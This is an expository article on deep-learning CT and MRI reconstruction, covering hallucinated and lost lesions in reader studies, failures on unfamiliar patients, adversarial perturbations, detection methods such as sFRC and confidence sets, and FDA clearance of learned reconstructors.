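Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination in a medical device as an error that its user would find plausible. They call it impactful if it harms the device's performance and benign if it makes no significant difference. Even a large error is not a hallucination if it is obvious and the user can trace it to a known fault of the machine. Whether an error counts as a hallucination depends on the user, because a false detail that misleads a patient or a piece of software may not mislead a radiologist. A benign hallucination can become harmful later if a doctor uses the scan for another decision.

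Their example compares two faulty CT images. One, from a scan that covered too few directions, has streaks that any radiologist would recognise. The other comes from a super-resolution network that had to restore the detail in a CT image downsampled by a factor of four. It shows two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots that the patient does not have, and they look like ordinary anatomy. The false features become evident only next to a reference image reconstructed from the complete measurements with a conventional formula. A radiologist would not have that reference, since the purpose of such a network is to avoid taking the complete measurements.

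Granstedt and colleagues count both images as impactful errors, but the errors differ in what a radiologist can do about them. Streaks show which parts of the image not to trust, and the radiologist can order another scan. Similarly, a radiologist who thinks a smoothing option has blurred a lesion can turn it off. A false loop of bowel prompts neither response. Granstedt and colleagues therefore argue that a network could leave patients worse off even if it made fewer harmful errors than an older method. They illustrate this with a mock diagram and no patient data, so they have not measured the effect.

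High image scores do not rule out lost or invented findings. According to Heckel and colleagues, the organisers of a public contest in learned MRI reconstruction found that many of the best-scoring networks produced hallucinations that SSIM did not capture. Some of these made abnormal structures look normal.

The bowel example shows that such errors can occur, but not how often they occur on hospital scanners. Granstedt and colleagues also cite a clinical MRI case in which a learned reconstruction inserted a false separation of cartilage from bone. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026) reports that, in a recent evaluation of two learned methods for high-resolution chest scans, the tendency to create false structures varied substantially with the method and the dose.

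### Small liver tumours at reduced dose

Reader studies, in which radiologists interpret images and researchers compare their findings with a reference, give a better idea of the harm to patients. Liver metastases, tumours that have spread to the liver from another organ, are a hard test because they are often only slightly brighter or darker than the tissue around them.

In *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) scanned 51 people with colorectal cancer twice in the same breath hold, once at standard dose and once with 65% less radiation. Three radiologists read the standard-dose scans as FBP images and the reduced-dose scans as learned reconstructions. The patients had 161 lesions with an average size of 7 mm, of which 127 were metastases.

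The radiologists rated the learned images as better, but of the 65 lesions of 5 mm or less, they found 47 on the learned images and 63 on the FBP images. Detection of larger lesions did not differ. Over all lesions, the radiologists' accuracy was 67% with the learned images and 80% with FBP, and they were less confident about the lesions they saw at reduced dose.

Jensen and colleagues changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, so we can't tell from their results which was responsible. Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*. They scanned 44 people with known metastases three times after one injection of contrast agent, at the standard dose and at about 54% and 36% of it. They reconstructed every scan both with GE's iterative method and with its learned product, TrueFidelity, at the highest strength.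 Two radiologists with more than 20 years of experience read the images in random order without knowing the dose or the method. A third radiologist set the reference standard, using the standard-dose scans and all the patient's earlier and later imaging.

The table shows the percentage of lesions that at least one of the two readers found, first with iterative and then with learned reconstruction.

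| Lesion size | Lesions | Standard dose | 54% of the dose | 36% of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 mm | 64 | 67 / 66 | 50 / 45 | 33 / 25 |
| 5 to 10 mm | 169 | 84 / 84 | 58 / 59 | 48 / 53 |
| over 10 mm | 115 | 90 / 91 | 80 / 86 | 86 / 87 |
| all | 348 | 83 / 83 | 64 / 65 | 58 / 59 |

Dose had a large effect on the detection of lesions up to 10 mm, and the reconstruction method had almost none. At the lowest dose, the readers found five fewer of the smallest lesions with the learned method than with the iterative one, but in the next size group they found more with the learned method. Njølstad and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods at any dose.

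The design slightly favours the standard dose, because the reference relied partly on those scans and the contrast agent had begun to fade by the time of the other two. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two methods, because both used the same measurements. An earlier study suggests that the loss is not limited to networks. Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT*, concluded that iterative reconstruction could not maintain radiologists' performance even after a modest dose reduction.

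Percentage dose reductions are hard to compare across hospitals because their standard doses differ. In the 2022 study, a 65% reduction lowered the scanner's dose index from 34.9 to 12.2 milligray (mGy), which is close to the 2025 study's standard dose of 14.2 mGy. Detection rates roughly agree at these similar doses. With learned reconstruction, radiologists found 72% of lesions up to 5 mm in the 2022 study and 66% in the 2025 study.

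Njølstad and colleagues also counted lesions that the readers reported but the reference did not confirm. Over the three doses, there were 64 with the iterative method and 59 with the learned one, and they were blood vessels, bile ducts, patches of fat and similar features. The network does not appear to have led the readers to report more false lesions. This is reassuring, but the count covers only one product and the liver lesions that two readers marked. At standard dose, the readers correctly classified fewer benign lesions with the learned method, 9 of 51 compared with 17 for the iterative method. At the lower doses the gap was only one or two lesions.

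Some liver studies did find a benefit. According to Njølstad and colleagues, *Low-dose liver CT* (Caruso, De Santis and colleagues, 2023) compared learned and iterative reconstruction at a fairly high dose of 24.1 mGy, and readers found 32 of 33 lesions of 5 mm or less with learned reconstruction and 26 with iterative. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (Kanan, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) also reported better detection. A third comparison, with only 25 lesions up to 10 mm, found no difference. The positive and negative results are compatible if a network helps readers use the information in a good scan but can't restore what is missing from a poor one.

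Tests on phantoms, which are artificial bodies, tend to give more favourable results. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* found that learned reconstruction improved detection of 1 cm lesions over both FBP and iterative reconstruction, but did not test smaller lesions. The Norwegian group behind the 2025 patient study had earlier found better detection with the same product in a phantom experiment with 20 readers (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2022, *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction*). A real liver contains vessels, ducts and fatty patches that resemble lesions, which may explain why the benefit did not carry over to patients.

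### Large dose cuts with little measured harm

The results are better for findings that stand out more. The table covers the two main liver studies and three patient studies summarised by Qurashi. It separates whether a hospital can lower the dose from whether the network is what makes this possible.

| Task | Patients | Dose reduction | Learned at low dose against standard or reference dose | Learned against iterative at the same low dose | Source |
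|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver metastases | 51 | 65% | 47 against 63 of 65 lesions up to 5 mm | not tested | Jensen and colleagues |
| Liver lesions | 44 | 64% | 45% against 79% of lesions up to 10 mm | no significant difference | Njølstad and colleagues |
| Malignant liver tumours | 296 | 67% | comparable | not tested | Qurashi |
| Bleeding in the head | 93 | 84% | not inferior | 99.3% against 98.6% sensitivity | Qurashi |
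| Urinary stones | 72 | 77% | 96.6% of stones found | comparable | Qurashi |

A urinary stone is much denser than the surrounding tissue, so it remains visible in a noisy image. In the studies of stones and bleeding, detection was about as good with iterative reconstruction as with the network at the same low dose, so the low-dose scans evidently contained enough information for the task.

The study of 296 patients is the strongest evidence that a learned method can preserve liver diagnoses at a much lower dose. The scanner split the dose between two X-ray tubes, and the low-dose image used only one tube's share of the same examination. Qurashi does not break the result down by lesion size, so a good average could hide a loss among the smallest tumours.

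For chest scans, *Clinical value of deep learning image reconstruction in chest computed tomography* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that learned reconstruction matches or exceeds the diagnostic performance of FBP and iterative methods, but calls for large studies of patient outcomes. Lung tissue is mostly air, so a solid nodule stands out by several hundred Hounsfield units, and good results for solid nodules are weak evidence about faint ones. Qurashi describes a study of 203 people in which learned reconstruction raised the nodule detection rate on ultra-low-dose scans, but the study used detection software trained at conventional doses.

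Qurashi's selection may also be too favourable. It is a narrative review, and Qurashi acknowledges that studies with positive results may be over-represented.

### Better-looking images and what they can hide

Many studies of dose reduction do not test whether radiologists find disease. In one that Qurashi summarises, chest scans with 81% less radiation scored 4.40 out of 5 for image quality with Philips's learned method and 1.42 with its iterative method, compared with 4.30 for standard-dose scans. The 100 participants were healthy people having check-ups, so the study could not have revealed a missed tumour. Sender, Böttcher and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning based image reconstruction enables reduced dose CT pulmonary angiography*, report that image quality was not inferior in reduced-dose scans for blood clots in the lungs, but this does not establish that readers find as many clots.

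Njølstad and colleagues found that readers can miss more lesions in images that have less noise. They measured noise as the spread of pixel values within small regions of the liver. Learned images at 36% of the dose had a noise of 8.8 Hounsfield units, compared with 11.2 for iterative images at standard dose. Yet readers found only 45% of the lesions up to 10 mm in the learned images, compared with 79% in the iterative images.

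The contrast-to-noise ratio, a common measure of image quality, gives the same false impression. It is the difference in brightness between two tissues divided by the noise. Learned reconstruction raised it by 67% on average, but nearly all of this follows from the 40% fall in noise, since 1/(1 − 0.40) is 1.67. The ratio was also measured between liver and muscle, which are large and easy to tell apart, so it does not show whether a 5 mm spot is still in the image.

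Detecting that spot depends on its signal relative to photon noise, which grows with the square root of the dose. At 36% of the dose, this ratio falls to 60% of its original value, so a lesion that stood out by 3 standard deviations now stands out by 1.8. A random clump of noise of the same size can easily look similar, so a network that removes such clumps also removes some lesions. It can still remove the finer speckle, which makes the image look clean.

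Processing can still help human readers, because people don't use all the information in a noisy image. But as the measurements get worse, more of the image comes from the training data, even though the image may look no worse. Granstedt and colleagues warn that readers may then overestimate how much they can learn from the image.

Qurashi adds that a cleaner appearance can make radiologists trust learned images too much. Some clinical studies found that learned reconstruction made readers more confident, but in the study by Jensen and colleagues, readers preferred the low-dose images and were less confident about the lesions in them. These ratings may also miss the more dangerous kind of confidence, because a lesion that doesn't show in the image gets no rating, and the reader may have no doubt that the liver is clean.

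### Scans and patients unlike the training data

Research benchmarks usually test a network on the kind of data it trained on. When Leuschner and colleagues compared learned methods in 2021, they split their apple scans so that the training and test sets had similar internal defects, and all their simulated chest scans had the same number of photons, angles and beams. This is a fair way to rank methods, but hospitals change scan settings from patient to patient. The CT networks that Antun and colleagues tested gave worse images when the number of angles rose.

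*Regulatory Science for Evaluation of Medical Imaging Devices*, a talk on FDA research (Ghammraoui, 2023), identifies noise texture, meaning the size and pattern of the speckles, as one important factor in how dose, filters and patient size affect networks that clean up individual slices. Lowering the tube output makes the speckles in an FBP image stronger but hardly changes their size. A sharper or softer filter changes their size, and a network trained on speckles of one size may mistake speckles of other sizes for anatomy or remove them poorly.

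Scanner software usually fits the image to the body, so the same grid of pixels covers a smaller area in a small child. In the simulations Ghammraoui describes, the image was 10% wider than the patient. A typical one-year-old is about 15 cm across, which gives an image about 16.5 cm wide. If the image has 512 pixels on each side, each pixel covers 0.32 mm, compared with 0.66 mm in an adult image 34 cm wide. A 1 mm speckle therefore spans about three pixels in the child and one and a half in the adult.

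The FDA researchers simulated phantoms from newborn to adult size and cleaned up the FBP images with a network trained only on adult scans. They found that the network may lose its advantage over FBP for children aged about one year or younger. Its benefit shrank because the noise differed from that in the training scans, so they suggest including such noise in training or training a separate network for small images.

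These results were preliminary and came from testing a research network on artificial bodies. Two studies of learned reconstruction in real paediatric CT, which Ghammraoui also cites, found benefits. The findings may not conflict, because most children who undergo CT are older than one. Ghammraoui gives a more worrying example from MRI, where a network trained on adult brains produced hallucinations in an image of a child's brain. He uses it to warn that expert opinions of a device's output may not be an adequate test.

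Qurashi lists further mismatches that could matter, such as using a network trained on adult chests at one tube voltage on children's abdomens at another, or on patients with metal implants. Rare diseases are also a concern because the training data contains few examples of them. These predictions are reasonable, but researchers have not yet measured how much performance changes for most commercial products.

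### How much do these failures share with attacks?

Granstedt and colleagues consider a device more likely to hallucinate if a small change in its input greatly changes its output. This instability and invented details both arise where the scanner records a feature faintly or not at all. An attacker can change such a feature with little effect on the measurements, and without an attacker the network fills the gap from its training data. Taking fewer measurements makes both problems worse, and the false bowel loops came from a network that had to restore detail missing from its input.

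A network that withstands every attack could still invent details, though, according to a theorem by Gottschling and colleagues on stable methods. Conversely, Granstedt and colleagues note that a worst-case attack can reveal that a network is unstable but doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the resulting image.

Losing a lesion is almost the reverse of an adversarial failure. In an attack, a tiny change in the sinogram changes the image too much, whereas a small metastasis disappears when a real difference between two patients changes the image too little. Training a network to respond less to changes in its input would help against attacks but could hide more lesions. The liver results do not suggest that network instability caused the losses, since iterative reconstruction lost as many lesions from the same scans.

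Attacks and unfamiliar patients are analogous only in that both give the network data unlike its training data. An infant's scan differs from an adult's throughout the image, and nobody chose the difference to cause harm. In the FDA simulations, this difference reduced the network's benefit but did not ruin the image. Resistance to attacks therefore gives little assurance about infants, or vice versa.

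The reader studies used commercial products, which the main attack studies did not test, so it is unknown whether the products most sensitive to attack also lose or invent the most findings without an attack. A direct test would measure both kinds of failure on the same reconstructor.

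## Which tests can expose an unreliable reconstructor?

A reconstructor can lose a real lesion, add a false one or greatly amplify a small change in the sinogram, and no single test detects all three faults. Routine phantom measurements can miss all of them. Better tests measure how often an observer finds known lesions, or compare small patches of an image with a reference, but both require knowing what the image should show. Methods that work without a reference can identify some bad images but can't prove that an image is correct.

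### Sharpness, noise and PSNR

Physicists test scanners by imaging phantoms. The bench tests Ghammraoui lists for learned reconstructors include measurements of CT number accuracy, uniformity, sharpness and noise. To measure sharpness, a physicist images a thin wire or an edge and calculates the modulation transfer function, the fraction of contrast that survives at each spatial frequency. To measure noise, the physicist images a uniform object and calculates the noise power spectrum, the strength of the noise at each frequency.

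These two curves describe a linear method such as FBP well. Its image of two objects together is the sum of its images of each one alone, so the blur measured on a wire also applies to a lesion. The anatomy also does not change how the method passes noise into the image.

Networks are nonlinear, so a network that does well on a wire or a water phantom can still erase a faint lesion. Software that flattened every local difference smaller than 20 Hounsfield units and left larger ones alone would make a wire 500 units brighter than its surroundings look sharp and a water phantom with noise of 5 units look smooth. It would also erase a liver metastasis 15 units darker than the tissue around it.

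Ghammraoui reports preliminary FDA research that measured image quality against uniform and anatomical backgrounds. Sharpness was similar in both, but for some networks the noise could be quite different. Developers don't usually train networks on phantom images, so a phantom is an unfamiliar input.

PSNR and SSIM have a different weakness: they average over the whole image, so losing a small lesion barely changes them. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated how much the PSNR changes when a network erases a lesion. If the lesion fills a fraction f of the volume, and the squared error there is r times the error elsewhere, the PSNR falls by

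10 · log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

For a small stroke of 100 mm³, about 6 mm across, in a 1.4-litre brain, PSNR falls by only 0.03 dB even if the mean squared error in the lesion is 100 times that in the background. The same calculation gives a drop of about 0.02 dB for a 5 mm metastasis in a 1.5-litre liver.

### Software that looks for lesions

A task-based test measures how well an observer can do a defined job with the images, such as detecting a faint disc 5 mm across. Radiologists can be the observers, but they take a long time to read hundreds of images, so physicists often use a model observer, which is software that does the same job.

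1. The tester collects many reconstructed images that contain the disc and many that do not.
2. The observer gives each image a score, t = Σ wⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the brightness of pixel j and wⱼ is its weight. The simplest observer uses the expected shape of the disc as its weights. The widely used channelized Hotelling observer first reduces the image to a few frequency bands, roughly as human vision does, and then chooses weights that allow for the noise.
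3. The tester calculates the detectability d′, which is the average score with the disc minus the average without it, divided by the spread of the scores.

If the scores follow a bell curve, an image with the disc outscores one without it 50% of the time at d′ = 0, 76% at d′ = 1 and 92% at d′ = 2. The test also works for nonlinear reconstructors because it uses their actual output. The imaginary software above would have a d′ of 0 for a lesion of 15 Hounsfield units, although it passed both phantom tests.

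The FDA's simulations of children used this kind of measure. For each body size, the researchers divided an object's detectability in the network's images by its detectability in FBP images. One such object was a 5 mm disc with a contrast of 7 Hounsfield units, imaged at a quarter of the dose. A ratio above 1 means the network improves detectability.

However, the result holds only for the chosen task. A network could preserve discs and still invent a loop of bowel. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider this the main obstacle to using task-based tests to detect hallucinations, which are varied and hard to predict.

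Some researchers now use a neural network as the observer, which creates a new problem. Balli and colleagues studied a network that had learned to reproduce human ratings of CT images of an acrylic phantom, which contained cylinders 3 to 7 mm across and was imaged at eight dose levels. People rated their confidence that a cylinder was present from 0 to 3 and marked its position, and the network predicted both the rating and the position.

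Balli and colleagues then used full knowledge of the network to add tiny perturbations to the images. An attack that takes one step along the gradient changed the network's rating in up to 75% of the images, with perturbations that people could not see. A search for the smallest effective perturbation succeeded in 52%. After adversarial training, the search succeeded in only 7%, but the one-step attack still succeeded in about 60% at larger perturbations.

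Any change of rating counted as a successful attack, including a step from 2 to 3, so these rates overstate how often the network would miss an object entirely. The images also had plain backgrounds. The finding still matters for testing because successful attacks mainly altered fine texture, which learned reconstructors also alter. A network observer could therefore rate a reconstructor's images wrongly even without an attack. A simple model observer can also be wrong, but its weights show which patterns change its score.

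### Comparing small patches with a reference

The FDA scientists Kc, Zeng, Soni and Badano developed a method to find hallucinations that whole-image scores miss. They call it scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC). It relies on two observations: hallucinations that escape the eye usually occupy small regions, and they tend to show up in a limited range of spatial frequencies. The software

1. takes the network's image and a reference image of the same slice, made by a conventional formula from complete measurements;
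2. cuts both into matching patches, 64 by 64 pixels in the main CT experiment, which is about 3 cm across;
3. takes the Fourier transform of each patch and groups the frequencies into rings, from coarse to fine detail;
4. calculates how well the two patches agree in each ring;
5. finds the frequency at which agreement first drops below a chosen level, here 0.5;
6. flags the patch if that frequency is at or below a second limit, called the hallucination threshold.

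The agreement in a ring is

Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the two transforms, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over the ring. The result is 1 if the patches match perfectly at the ring's frequencies and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The middle frequencies are the informative ones, because the coarsest rings nearly always agree, even when the patch contains a hallucination, and the finest nearly always disagree because they are mostly noise. To set the threshold, Kc and colleagues marked known hallucinations in five images, with advice from a medical officer, and found the frequency at which agreement failed in each. They chose 0.33 cycles per millimetre, which corresponds to details about 1.5 mm wide.

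One study tested two networks, the older SRGAN and the newer SR-WGAN, that restore detail to CT images shrunk by a factor of four. Both had trained on smooth images from six patients. The test set contained 188 slices (12,032 patches) from another patient, in a smooth version and a sharper one that the networks had not trained on. The table also includes bicubic interpolation, a standard, non-learned formula for enlarging images.

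| Method | Test images | PSNR (dB) | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | smooth | 33.85 | 36.8% |
| SRGAN | smooth | 36.74 | 3.7% |
| SR-WGAN | smooth | 39.93 | 4.2% |
| Bicubic interpolation | sharp | 32.86 | 39.0% |
| SRGAN | sharp | 33.72 | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN | sharp | 36.05 | 7.5% |

Sharper images raised the flagged share by about three quarters for both networks, which is a useful warning about unfamiliar data. SR-WGAN had a PSNR 2 to 3 dB higher than SRGAN's but slightly more flagged patches. Kc and colleagues say SR-WGAN may hallucinate more, or the test may have raised more false alarms. They also confirmed that SRGAN turned some fat into air, which could badly mislead radiologists, who are trained to look for even small amounts of air where it doesn't belong.

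The flagged share includes lost detail as well as invented features, because Kc and colleagues count both as hallucination. The row for interpolation shows this. Interpolation cannot invent a blood vessel, but it blurs the image, and blur also destroys agreement at the middle frequencies. A person therefore still has to look at each flagged patch to learn what went wrong.

One test for sparse-view CT used PAIL, a recent method that combines a network with the physics of the scan, on an image made from 36 views. The software flagged no patches with the threshold at 0.33 cycles per millimetre, but it flagged several regions when the threshold was raised to 0.50 and the patches were made smaller. Comparison with the reference, in consultation with a medical officer, confirmed changes to the bowel, false dark bands and missing boundaries between muscles. No rate was reported for this experiment.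 Raising the threshold step by step can show how much fine detail a method recovers reliably, which here was up to about a third of the finest frequency the pixels can represent, but not half.

Classical methods can also fail the sFRC test. On brain MRI with a third of the usual data, it flagged 21.4% of patches from TV minimisation and 21.9% from a U-Net.

The experiments are limited because the tuning images came from the same patient as the test images and the CT super-resolution data contained no added noise. Nobody has measured how many hallucinations the method misses, but in one slice it missed several that it caught in neighbouring slices. The greatest practical limit is that the method needs a reference image. A developer can make one by discarding part of a complete scan, but a patient who has had only a low-dose scan has no such image.

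### An image can fit the data and still be wrong

Checking an image against the patient's own sinogram needs no reference image, but a good match does not prove that the image is right. For example, suppose a scanner measures only the row and column totals of a two-by-two image. If the body has a density of 1 in the top left and bottom right pixels and 0 in the others, all four totals are 1. An image with the dense pixels in the top right and bottom left gives the same totals, so it matches the data exactly even though both dense pixels are in the wrong place.

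Linear algebra can separate what the data support from what they don't. Any image û can be written as

û = A⁺Aû + (û − A⁺Aû)

A is the scanner model, and its pseudoinverse A⁺ gives the smallest image that fits a given set of measurements. The measurements determine the first part. The second part lies in the null space, so the network or another prior must have supplied it. In the four-pixel example, the first part is a flat image with 0.5 everywhere, and the second adds or subtracts 0.5 in a chequered pattern. The true and false images differ only in the second part.

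Hallucination maps use this split to show where a reconstruction has errors caused by the prior. Kc and colleagues used a version by Bhadra and colleagues to tune their own test on MRI. This version requires the full scanner model and can need too much memory for large scans. The raw map also needs a cut-off, and there is no general rule for choosing one. Without the true image, the split can show only which features came from the prior, and some of those will be correct.

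A mismatch check is still worth running because a poor match is strong evidence of a fault. It would have caught learned primal-dual's worst failures under attack, but hardly any of FBP-Unet's.

### Confidence sets from photon counts

Software can use the statistics of photon noise to work out which images could reasonably have produced the recorded counts, which is a more precise check than requiring a close match. Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, build a set of images that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

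For any candidate image x, the Beer–Lambert law gives the average count at each detector element, and the Poisson distribution then gives the probability p(y | x) of the recorded counts y. The software processes the scan one angle at a time:

1. It reconstructs an image from the angles so far.
2. It uses this image to predict the counts at the next angle.
3. It adds −log p(y | image) to a running total β, so a bad prediction adds more than a good one.

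At the end, a candidate x belongs to the set if

−Σ log p(y | x) ≤ β + log(1/δ)

where the sum runs over the same angles and δ is the permitted failure rate. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and log(1/δ) is about 3.

The guarantee follows from a quantity M, the product over all angles of the ratio between the probability that the prediction gave to the recorded counts and their probability under the true image. If the true image generated the counts, the average value of M is 1, whatever the predictions were. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Since log M is the total for the true image minus β, the true image stays in the set with probability at least 95%.

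This works with any reconstructor, because a bad network makes β larger and the set wider, but the guarantee still holds. Gätzner and Kirschner tested this on simulated scans of lungs, a circuit and a composite material, with 100 images of each. For every method, the true image fell outside the set in no more than 5% of trials. On the circuit at the highest dose, β exceeded the total for the true image by about 1.6 million with FBP, 230,000 with a classical iterative method and 44,000 with a diffusion model, so better predictions gave much smaller sets.

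They also used the sets to detect hallucinations, by drawing images from a diffusion model and rejecting those outside the set. The rejected images had much lower PSNRs than the accepted ones.

A small lesion is harder to check. Erasing a nodule whose signal is k standard deviations raises the left-hand side of the inequality by about k²/2 on average, which is about 1 for the faint 3 mm nodule described earlier and about 12.5 for the 7 mm one. The permitted margin is at least 3 even if the predictions are perfect, so the check can't reliably reject an image that has lost the 3 mm nodule. With a margin in the thousands, an image that has lost the 7 mm nodule could pass too. The sets seem to be tighter at low dose, where the true image fell outside the set up to 3% of the time, but the nodule's signal is also weaker there.

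The guarantee also depends on knowing how the scanner produces counts. The simulations used one X-ray energy, parallel beams and ideal Poisson noise. Scattered photons, patient movement or an attacker who altered the counts would break these assumptions. Gätzner and Kirschner call for further validation before anyone uses the method for medical analysis.

### Error maps learned from earlier patients

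Conformal prediction bases its guarantee on data from earlier patients instead of on physics. A developer runs the reconstructor on calibration patients with reference images, measures the errors, and uses them to set the width of an error interval for each new patient. With 99 calibration patients, a new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error 5% of the time.

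*Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography* (2025) applies this approach to CT, relates the intervals to anatomical structures, and reports tighter intervals than competing methods. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, use the same approach to score hallucinations. Their method breaks an image into details of different sizes and directions and measures how far the true value of each lies outside its interval. Some networks with similar accuracy had different hallucination scores, which is a reason to measure both. The experiments used astronomical images and everyday photographs, and the method needs true images for both calibration and scoring.

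Gätzner and Kirschner point out that standard conformal guarantees hold on average over a population, not for each object. With a permitted failure rate of 5%, the intervals could be wrong for every patient with a disease that affects 2% of people, and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble the calibration patients, which is not true when a child is scanned on a system calibrated on adults.

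Uncertainty maps can also reveal the effects of an attack, but only partly. Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, trained a U-Net to repair CT images from scans with a 30-degree gap in the angles, then attacked it to corrupt a square patch of the output. They compared three ways of estimating uncertainty at each pixel. The correlation between the change in estimated uncertainty and the change in the image was 0.56 for the best method and 0.28 for the weakest. The attack was not designed to keep the uncertainty low, and one that was might have hidden the damage better.

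### Looking for anatomy in the removed noise

For software that only removes noise, a simpler check is to subtract its output from its input. The difference should look like pure noise. If an organ's outline or a blood vessel shows up in it, the software has removed or altered real structure. A false feature that the software added would also appear, with the opposite sign.

Ahn and Kim (2024), in *AntiHalluciNet*, trained a network to find such structure and rate it from 0 to 1. Of the three denoisers they tested, the commercial product ClariCT.AI scored best at 0.15, followed by the research networks CTformer at 0.21 and RED-CNN at 0.28. SSIM ranked them in the same order, but it needed a reference image.

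The check is weakest at the lowest doses. When Ahn and Kim hid known structures in simulated noise, the average score was 0.83 at 75% of the normal dose, 0.57 at 50% and 0.36 at 25%. Regions without structure scored 0.01 to 0.03, so false alarms were rare. The network would probably miss a lesion fainter than the noise around it, as would a radiologist.

### Attacking a reconstructor to test it

Antun and colleagues intended their three-part stability test to search for the most damaging disturbance, which none of the methods above does. They meant it for regulators such as the FDA as well as for researchers.

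Searching for harmful perturbations requires the network's parameters, or at least a way to calculate how each measurement affects the image. Manufacturers have this access and outside testers usually don't. The other two parts, inserting small details and changing the number of views, only require software that accepts altered raw data. A tester could also feed a commercial product a perturbation computed for FBP, since such perturbations degraded the images from every research network that Gandikota and colleagues tried. But a product that passed this test could still have weaknesses of its own, as learned primal-dual did.

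A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too short, as the 20-step searches on chest CT probably were. A test for regulators would have to fix the number of steps, the number of starting points and the size of the perturbation, preferably set relative to photon noise. It should also measure how much perturbations of the same size damage FBP reconstructions, because some damage is unavoidable in any method that recovers fine detail.

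Kc and colleagues also argue that a harmful perturbation doesn't show what event inside a scanner could cause it and gives no direct way to find hallucinations in ordinary images. Stress tests are therefore most useful for comparing versions of a product during development.

### What researchers test in practice

Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of accelerated brain MRI and found that only 18 (7%) recorded both a score such as PSNR and an assessment by human readers on the same data. Without both, nobody can check whether a better score means a better diagnosis. None of the studies reported a correlation between such scores and radiologists' diagnostic ratings.

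Of the 84 studies that reported a pixel-based score, 60 reported no reader assessment, uncertainty estimate or perceptual score. None of the 263 studies used a model observer, but the search terms did not include that phrase, so the search may have missed some that did. Reader assessment appeared in 32% of studies published before 2020 and 21% of those from 2023 to 2026. Among the four largest families of methods, studies of generative methods mentioned hallucinations most often (39%), but only 11% of those studies involved readers.

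Mai and colleagues took most of these labels from titles, abstracts and keywords, so the true numbers are probably higher. The review covers MRI, and CT research may differ, but the review's explanation for the gap could apply to both. Engineering journals tend to publish code without reader assessments, and clinical journals tend to do the opposite. Only 13 studies had both. None of the public datasets that researchers used was assembled for acute stroke or bleeding, so scores on them can't show whether a network erases those findings.

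### What a hospital physicist can check

A physicist can't inspect a commercial network's parameters but can control what goes into the scanner. Before a hospital adopts a learned reconstructor, the physicist can scan phantoms with each planned protocol and reconstruct the same raw data with both filtered back projection and the network. The CT numbers, sharpness and noise measured in these images then serve as a baseline, though they are weak evidence of how the network will perform on patients.

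Small, faint inserts are more informative than wires, especially at the lowest dose in use. The physicist should include the smallest lesions that matter for the examination, and phantoms the size of a small child if the hospital scans children. A simple model observer can compare the two reconstructions and show whether a claimed dose reduction holds for faint objects. A phantom with realistic organs, scanned once at full dose and once at low dose, provides a reference for sFRC, although Kc and colleagues warn that noise may require extra tuning.

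The physicist can repeat these measurements at regular intervals and after every software update, because an update may change the network without changing the name of the setting. If an observer finds 80% of the inserts before an update and 70% after it, the physicist needs about 290 images with an insert from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reading that many images is feasible for software but laborious for people.

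Hospitals can check patient scans too. While the scanner still holds the raw data, the physicist can reconstruct a sample of scans with FBP, subtract the network's images and look for anatomy in the difference. Radiologists can also record lesions that appear on a later scan and check whether the network's earlier image hid them. This would find some of the losses that phantoms miss, but only after the patient had received a report.

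## What must manufacturers prove to regulators?

In the United States, a manufacturer of CT reconstruction software must show that the software is as safe and effective as a product already on the market. For two learned reconstructors, the public evidence consists of phantom measurements and radiologists' ratings of image quality, and includes no adversarial or other worst-case test. From 2 August 2028, the European Union's AI Act will require medical device manufacturers to address adversarial examples, but products already on sale are exempt as long as their design does not change.

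### The 510(k) comparison

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. CT scanners and their reconstruction software belong to class II, the middle class, under 21 CFR 892.1750. They usually reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale.

The new device and the older one it is compared with must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the difference raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the older one. A device that fails this comparison must go through a longer review, such as full premarket approval.

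Regulatory review of a neural network depends heavily on what counts as a different question. Any reconstruction method can blur an image or leave noise in it, and standard tests measure both. Inventing realistic anatomy, or greatly magnifying a tiny change in the sinogram, looks more like a new kind of failure. But iterative methods also lose small lesions, and localized attacks also work on filtered back-projection (FBP), so a manufacturer can argue that networks differ from older methods only in degree.

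### GE's clearance in 2019

The FDA cleared GE's TrueFidelity on 12 April 2019 under the name Deep Learning Image Reconstruction. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, hosts a copy of the public file, *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, which contains the FDA's letter and GE's own summary.

GE's main predicate was ASiR-V, its own iterative reconstruction software, which the FDA had cleared in 2014. Both products model the noise in the scanner's measurements in the same way, but ASiR-V uses a statistical model of the scanned object and TrueFidelity uses a trained network. GE designed the network to match the noise texture of FBP images and the performance of ASiR-V in noise reduction, sharpness, streak suppression and the detection of faint objects. GE stated that the software introduced no new risks, warnings or limitations.

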